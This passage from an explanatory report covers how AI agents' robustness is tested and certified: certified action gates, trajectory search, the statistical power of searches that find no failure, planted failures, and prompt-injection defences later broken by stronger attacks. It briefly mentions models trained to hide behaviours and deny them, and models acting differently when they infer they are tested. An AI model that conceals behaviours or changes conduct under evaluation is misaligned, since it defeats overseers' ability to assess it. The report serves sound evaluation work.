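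In one example, an agent tries to approve a transaction whose risk score of 0.46 is labelled as coming from a credit check. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen.

| True source | Score as reported (0.46) | Highest plausible score (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check (limit 0.60) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sanctions screen (limit 0.52) | Allowed | Not allowed |

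A wrong label or a wrong score alone would be harmless, but together they make the approval unsafe, as with the rebooking agent's renamed tool and delay. Delattre and colleagues use cases like this to prove that separate certificates for the categories and the numbers do not certify the two together, so a tester who wants a guarantee about combined perturbations has to prove it for the combinations.

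CAGE lists every possible set of categories (8 to 18 in the measured settings) and checks the worst numerical values for each. If the policy consists of linear limits, this check is exact and takes less than a microsecond. If nobody has written the policy as code, CAGE must train a network to imitate it, and the certificate then covers the network's decisions, which may differ from the policy's. One version uses smoothing, with a default error risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision. Over a million decisions, that permits up to 1,000 invalid certificates on average.

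Delattre and colleagues tested the gates on 6,032 records based on real card transactions, each safe as reported but unsafe somewhere in its uncertainty set. An exact check of the reported values therefore allowed all of them. A language model judge allowed 92 percent. When the same model was given a description of the uncertainty set and told to consider the worst case, it allowed between 0 and 100 percent, depending on which of three equivalent phrasings the instruction used. The exact version of CAGE allowed none. The problem also occurs with rules that were not written for the study. In France, the income ceiling for social housing depends on the zone, and a check of the reported values approved all 1,773 test cases in which a wrong zone and a small income error together would have made the applicant ineligible.

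To provide this guarantee, the gate blocks many actions. On ordinary traffic, the exact version cleared 57 percent of card transactions and 46 percent of server-monitoring decisions, and sent the rest to human review. The versions with trained networks cleared only 2 to 14 percent. Some blocking is unavoidable, since any gate with such a guarantee has to refuse every case close enough to a limit.

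The guarantee holds only within the uncertainty set. Delattre and colleagues chose the 0.10 limit to cover at least 95 percent of the numerical drift they measured after injecting faults, and drift beyond it can cause the gate to approve a wrong action. Data about the same card exceeded that limit after about ten seconds. As they allowed older data, the whole system's share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8 to 7.1 percent, although every certificate was correct for the set it covered. They didn't measure how often such faults occur in deployed agents. Each certificate proves only that one action is permitted, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

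CAGE and systems like FIDES guard against different errors. Delattre and colleagues compared CAGE with CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that, like FIDES, controls where data may flow. CaMeL blocked a value that an attacker had injected, which CAGE allowed because the number was well within the limits. CaMeL allowed the transaction with the doubtful label and score, which CAGE blocked.

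### Searching the agent's own outputs

A different proposal keeps the input fixed and examines everything the agent might do with it. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, call their method BOA. A trajectory is everything that the model writes and the tools return in one episode. BOA's definition asks for a list of every trajectory whose probability is at least a chosen fraction, ε, of what is typical for its length. The safety score is then

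S = total probability of the safe trajectories on the list / total probability of all trajectories on the list

A complete list would be a kind of exhaustive proof for one input, but even a perfect score could be misleading. Suppose an agent has one safe trajectory with a probability of 10 percent and 90,000 unsafe ones of the same length, each with a probability of 0.001 percent. With ε at 0.01, every unsafe trajectory falls below the threshold, so the agent scores 1 even though it acts unsafely 90 percent of the time.

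The experiments don't produce a complete list of likely trajectories either. BOA builds the tree of possible outputs in chunks of four tokens, keeps at most ten chunks at each point, and stops after 600 seconds per prompt. Three plausible tokens at each position already make 81 possible chunks. On average the searches ended after 122 to 358 seconds, so many stopped before the time limit, but because of the cap on chunks they may still have missed likely trajectories. Lin and colleagues report that for most models a search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. Twenty ordinary runs without an unsafe action would bound the unsafe rate only at 14 percent.

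The reported score also differs from the definition. It is the share of explored trajectories that a judge model labeled safe, and the search is designed to favor branches that look unsafe, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean the agent acts safely 53 percent of the time.

The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion, all now old. Lin and colleagues report results for 72 prompts, although the selection they describe (six prompts from each of eight risk categories) gives 48. On prompts where all four models had acted safely in a single run that used the most likely token at every step, the larger Llama scored 0.88, so BOA found unsafe trajectories that the single run had missed. Each of these trajectories is evidence of a possible failure if the judge was right about it. But Lin and colleagues compared BOA only with that single run, so the results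 don't show that it finds more unsafe trajectories than random runs using the same number of tokens.

### Why whole agents resist proof

BOA needs the probability of each token, and interval bounds need the weights. Companies that sell access to their best models keep the weights private, so outside testers are limited to repeated runs, votes and external rules. The companies themselves could attempt the calculation, but the methods that work on BERT-tiny would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude.

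A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so no one can prove that it will never write a harmful tool call. A proof has to show instead that the agent's probability of success stays above a threshold under every combination of perturbations. Calculating that probability exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every successful trajectory. Many operators exclude unlikely tokens, which makes some outputs impossible but leaves far too many to list.

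Guarantees are harder to prove for longer episodes. An agent's actions affect what it reads next, so a proof has to cover every possible reply to every possible action, and the number of cases grows with each step. Overall confidence also falls. If an agent makes twenty decisions, each with a 95 percent certificate, and the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty certificates are valid is only about 36 percent. Keeping the risk of any invalid certificate at or below 5 percent, whether or not the errors are independent, would require 99.75 percent confidence for each decision.

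Tools change too, and a proof covers only the version analysed. Checking each new tool on its own isn't enough because what an agent does with it also depends on the request, earlier replies and any text an attacker has added, as *PACE* (2026) points out. No inspection of the tool or its description can list all of those.

Finally, a proof guarantees only the success criterion it is stated for. For example, an agent proven to pass the τ-bench check under every combination of perturbations could still process returns that the customer never confirmed.

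## What it shows when a search finds no failure

Most evidence about an agent's worst case comes from searches, because developers can prove very little about whole agents. Suppose a search tries 100 of the rebooking agent's 1,048,576 combinations and the agent passes under all of them. This is a null search result, and the airline has to decide how far to trust it.

### One failure is enough to refute

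The claim that no combination in the set breaks the agent is much easier to refute than to prove. One breaking combination refutes it, as long as the changes are valid, the success check is right and fresh runs confirm the failure. The 100 successes leave 1,048,476 combinations untested, any of which could break the agent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image classifiers, where an attacker needs only one way around a defence but its designer has to show that there is none. A formal guarantee covers the untested combinations too, as long as its assumptions hold.

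A test can leave out every combination of two or more perturbations. Xu and colleagues applied each of their twelve perturbation families separately and left combinations to future work. If testers could switch each family on or off independently, there would be 4,096 possible combinations, and testing one family at a time would cover 13, including the run with no perturbations.

A search that finds no failure can give some confidence that none exists, if the tester knows how good the search is at finding failures. Some software testers go too far in concluding that a null result is then worth nothing. *STADS* cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that if a fuzzer finds no vulnerability, nobody can claim with any confidence that none exists, however long it ran. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) treats two questions as statistical: how much assurance a campaign that exposes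 no bugs provides, and when it is safe to stop.

### How much a null result should change a belief

The power of a search is the probability that it would find a breaking combination if the set contained one. If 100 of 200 agents are fragile, meaning they have a breaking combination, a search with 60 percent power and no false alarms would find the problem in 60 of them and miss it in 40. It would also find nothing in the 100 sound agents, so 40 of the 140 agents with a null result, or 29 percent, would be fragile. With 95 percent power, the search would miss five fragile agents, and about 5 percent of the agents with a null result (5 of 105) would be fragile.

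In general, the odds that a breaking combination exists change as follows:

odds after a null result = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false alarm rate)

With no false alarms, the probability that a breaking combination exists falls to these levels:

| Probability before the search | After a null result, 25% power | 60% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 43% | 29% | 5% |
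| 90% | 87% | 78% | 31% |

The bottom row might suit an agent whose earlier versions all had breaking combinations. Even if a very good search finds none in the current version, the probability that one exists is still 31 percent.

A null result, meaning that a search found no failure, is weaker evidence that an agent is sound if the search often reports failures in sound agents. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a procedure finds harm in 90 percent of high-risk models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a null result cuts the odds of high risk ninefold. If it instead finds harm in 85 percent of acceptable models, a null result cuts the odds by only a third, and five independent null results are together weaker evidence than one from the procedure with fewer false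 alarms. Testers can keep the false alarm rate low by re-testing every combination of perturbations that appears to cause a failure.

The power a tester needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In another of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds that the agent is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence must then cut those odds a hundredfold, which would require 99 percent power from a single search with no false alarms.

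Power also depends on the kind of failure. The 300 random draws considered earlier have nearly 100 percent power against failures that require two particular settings, but only 25 percent against those that require five. If each kind has a prior probability of 50 percent, a null result makes a two-setting failure very unlikely but lowers the probability of a five-setting failure only to 43 percent. A claim that a search has 95 percent power is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which failures the search can find.

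How much it helps to repeat a search depends on whether the attempts are independent. If each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of finding any breaking combination that exists, three null results lower the probability that one exists from 50 to 6 percent. But 60 percent power could also mean that the search always finds three fifths of the possible failures and never finds the rest. Three null results would then lower the probability only to 29 percent, the same as a single null result. Kaur also counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, however many prompts it adjusts.

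Kaur argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. The example compares failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent in a test of 520 prompts, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five harmful answers. This comparison concerns how often a model fails, and one confirmed combination of perturbations that breaks the agent still refutes the claim that none exists.

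### Planting failures for the search to find

Testers rarely know how likely a search is to find a failure that exists. Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a particular capability, but almost never report how often their procedures detect that capability.

For the rebooking agent, a tester could add a hidden rule that makes it charge twice whenever the request is reworded and the agent's search returns a page about pets. A colleague who doesn't know the rule then runs the search for failures. If that search finds 18 of 20 planted failures, its estimated power is 90 percent, with a one-sided 95 percent lower bound of 72 percent. If the probability of a breaking combination was 50 percent before the search, a null result would reduce it to 9 percent at the estimated power, or 22 percent at the lower bound.

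If each search takes 600 episodes, searching for 20 planted failures takes 12,000 episodes and costs about $43,000 at the Claude Opus 4.1 rate. A tester can avoid most of that cost by running the search on a simple program that imitates the agent's scores, but the estimate is then only as realistic as the program.

Planted failures may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. On 16 targets from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 known real bugs in the same software. Someone who used only the planted bugs to measure the fuzzers' power would have estimated it at 85 percent. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were too close to the parts of each program that fuzzers reach most easily. Testers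 of agents could make a similar mistake by planting only failures that depend on two obvious changes.

The bias can also go the other way. A real failure may give warning signs, such as a skipped check, that lead a graded search towards it. A planted rule that triggers only when every condition is met gives no such signs, so the search may have less power against it than against real failures.

Using past failures instead of invented ones makes the test more realistic, but somebody has already found those failures. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) compared defects that developers caught before release with those they missed. Measures of code size, complexity and editing history were related to one another differently in the two groups. This doesn't show how much harder the missed defects were to find, but it is a reason to doubt that a search would find both kinds equally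 well.

How easily a search finds a planted failure also depends on how testers planted it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and to deny having it. They then had an AI agent investigate the models. Its success varied greatly with the training method, and behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to detect than those taught through demonstrations. An estimate of power based on one method would therefore have been wrong for the other.

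### Comparing a partial search with a complete one

If the perturbation set is small, a tester can run every combination and then check how many of the failures a partial search finds. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with their 240 driving prompts. On average, the full search found about 105 unstable settings. Searches of a quarter of the space found about 26 on average, no more than a random sample of that size would find.

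But what a null result shows depends on the search's chance of finding at least one failure. When 105 of the 240 settings are unstable, 60 random settings are almost certain to include one, so even a poor search would appear to have nearly 100 percent power. If only one setting were unstable, 60 random settings would have a 25 percent chance of including it. A tester can make the comparison more useful by tightening the threshold until only a few settings in the small set count as unstable.

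Results from a small set of settings may not apply to a large one. Testing 60 settings covers a quarter of a set of 240, but only 0.006 percent of a set of 1,048,576. The larger set can also contain failures that depend on more changes than the smaller set allows.

### Running a second search method

Comparing the results of two independent search methods can show roughly how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds 20 breaking combinations and another finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first method found two thirds of the second's combinations, which suggests that its 20 are two thirds of a total of about 30. Together the methods found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked animals in a second.

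The estimate is too low if both methods favour the same easy failures, because their findings overlap more than those of independent methods would. If neither method finds a failure, there is no overlap to measure. The tester can instead compare the methods on an older or weaker agent, but has to assume that they would perform similarly on the new one.

A second search method can show that a null result was weak. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) compared a new automated search with the standard tool on 24 defences. On ten of them, the new search found between 3.0 and 50.8 percent additional failures.

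### When discoveries stop

Testers can also plot the number of distinct failures against the number of episodes. A flattening curve suggests that few failures remain within reach of the search. If the search found no failures, testers can instead plot the number of new tool-call sequences or the lowest success rate found so far.

A flat curve may instead mean that the search is stuck, for instance because its score rewards extra tool calls and so steers it away from inputs that cause the double payment.

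Athalye and colleagues list signs that a search is stuck, which testers can adapt to agents. One sign is that random sampling finds failures that a guided search misses with the same budget. Another is that failures become harder to find when harsher perturbations are allowed in addition to the mild ones. A search with no limits on its changes should be able to make any agent fail, for instance by replacing the request with nonsense, so if it can't, the search is at fault.

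Passing these checks doesn't establish that the search works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as sufficient, because some searches get stuck without showing any of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said the list might not cover every case.

A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Kaur points out that power measured on a reference model would then overstate the search's power on the model under test.

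### Robustness claims that did not last

Later tests have overturned many null results in research on defences against adversarial attacks. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven had the same weakness: they stopped the usual searches from working but left the classifiers vulnerable. Better tests defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The tests did not overturn the claims for min-max training, one of the other two defences.

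Designers then improved their tests. Almost none used attacks tailored to their own defence in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 defences they examined. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so the result doesn't come from leaving out failed attempts. They needed only existing technical tools, and blamed the designers' failure to find successful attacks on how they had used those tools.

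The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences meant to block prompt injection or attempts to obtain harmful answers. The defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but stronger attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. Against one defence, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent on the same benchmark of agent tasks.

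Nasr and colleagues also give a rare indication of how often a search finds a failure when one exists. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. If the automated search had a 69 percent chance of finding an existing failure in general, a search that found none would lower the probability that a failure exists from 50 percent to 24 percent.

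These counts don't estimate how often null results for agents will prove wrong, because the researchers chose prominent or instructive defences and the attackers could often write any text they liked, while a set of accidental changes is usually narrower. But the designers' tests clearly had little power to detect the attacks that later succeeded. Designers also benefit from publishing a null result for their own system, which is a good reason to have someone else repeat the search.

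### Guarantees, frequencies and unlikely failures

A formal guarantee does not depend on a search's power to find failures, but it may cover the wrong property or too small a set of inputs. *STADS* recounts how a hacker stole $31 million in 2017 from Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Its protocol had a formal proof of security, but the software that implemented the protocol had a flaw. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certificates for image classifiers typically cover changes too small for a person to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes successful attacks on certified defences. A search that finds no failure among realistic changes can therefore be more useful than a proof about changes too small to matter.

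For accidental faults, how often failures occur may matter more than whether a breaking combination exists. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) makes this point about software releases, where developers need to know how likely a user is to encounter a bug. A fuzzer's chance of finding the bug doesn't measure this, because it depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs. Similarly, an airline concerned with accidental faults needs a statistical bound on the failure rate from ordinary traffic, even if a powerful search has found no failures.

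A search for the worst case can also direct effort to the wrong problem. Suppose one rare combination occurs once in a million bookings and always makes the agent fail, while a common rewording occurs in a tenth of bookings and raises the failure rate by one percentage point. At a million bookings a year, the rare combination causes about one failure and the rewording about 1,000. Engineers should fix the rewording first unless an attacker can produce the rare combination or it does far more harm. The search by Chakraborty and colleagues treats the loss of each sensor equally, but they suggest adding a penalty for losses that are less likely in practice. With that penalty, a search that found no failure would be weaker evidence about rare combinations.

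### What to report

Readers can judge a null result only if they know how the tester obtained it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no common protocol for reporting such tests. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries, but a useful report on an agent could be shorter. An invented example for the rebooking agent might contain:

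| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Ten named perturbations with four settings each, on one rebooking task; a success rate below 50 percent counts as breaking |
| Validity check | Two people read 50 random combinations and agreed that the correct booking was unchanged and still possible |
| Search method | Tree search with a published graded score |
| Search budget | 100 combinations and 600 episodes, costing about $2,200 |
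| Repeats | Five episodes per combination, then 20 fresh episodes for each of the five lowest-scoring ones |
| Measured power | Found 18 of 20 planted failures that needed two changes and 5 of 20 that needed four |
| Model version | Exact version and test dates, with the versions of the tools and system instructions |

Testers must also report what they counted. In a document that Kaur cites, Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an older model, gave harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer. Testers of agents could count tasks, combinations or episodes. These counts aren't interchangeable, because episodes on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, 300 episodes spread over 30 tasks provide about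 as much information as 158 independent episodes if the correlation within each task is 0.1.

If a reader initially put the chance that each kind of breaking combination exists at 50 percent, the example report would lower it to about 9 percent for failures that need two changes, but only to 43 percent for those that need four. If the airline later switches to a new model, it needs to repeat the search, because the null result applies only to the version tested.
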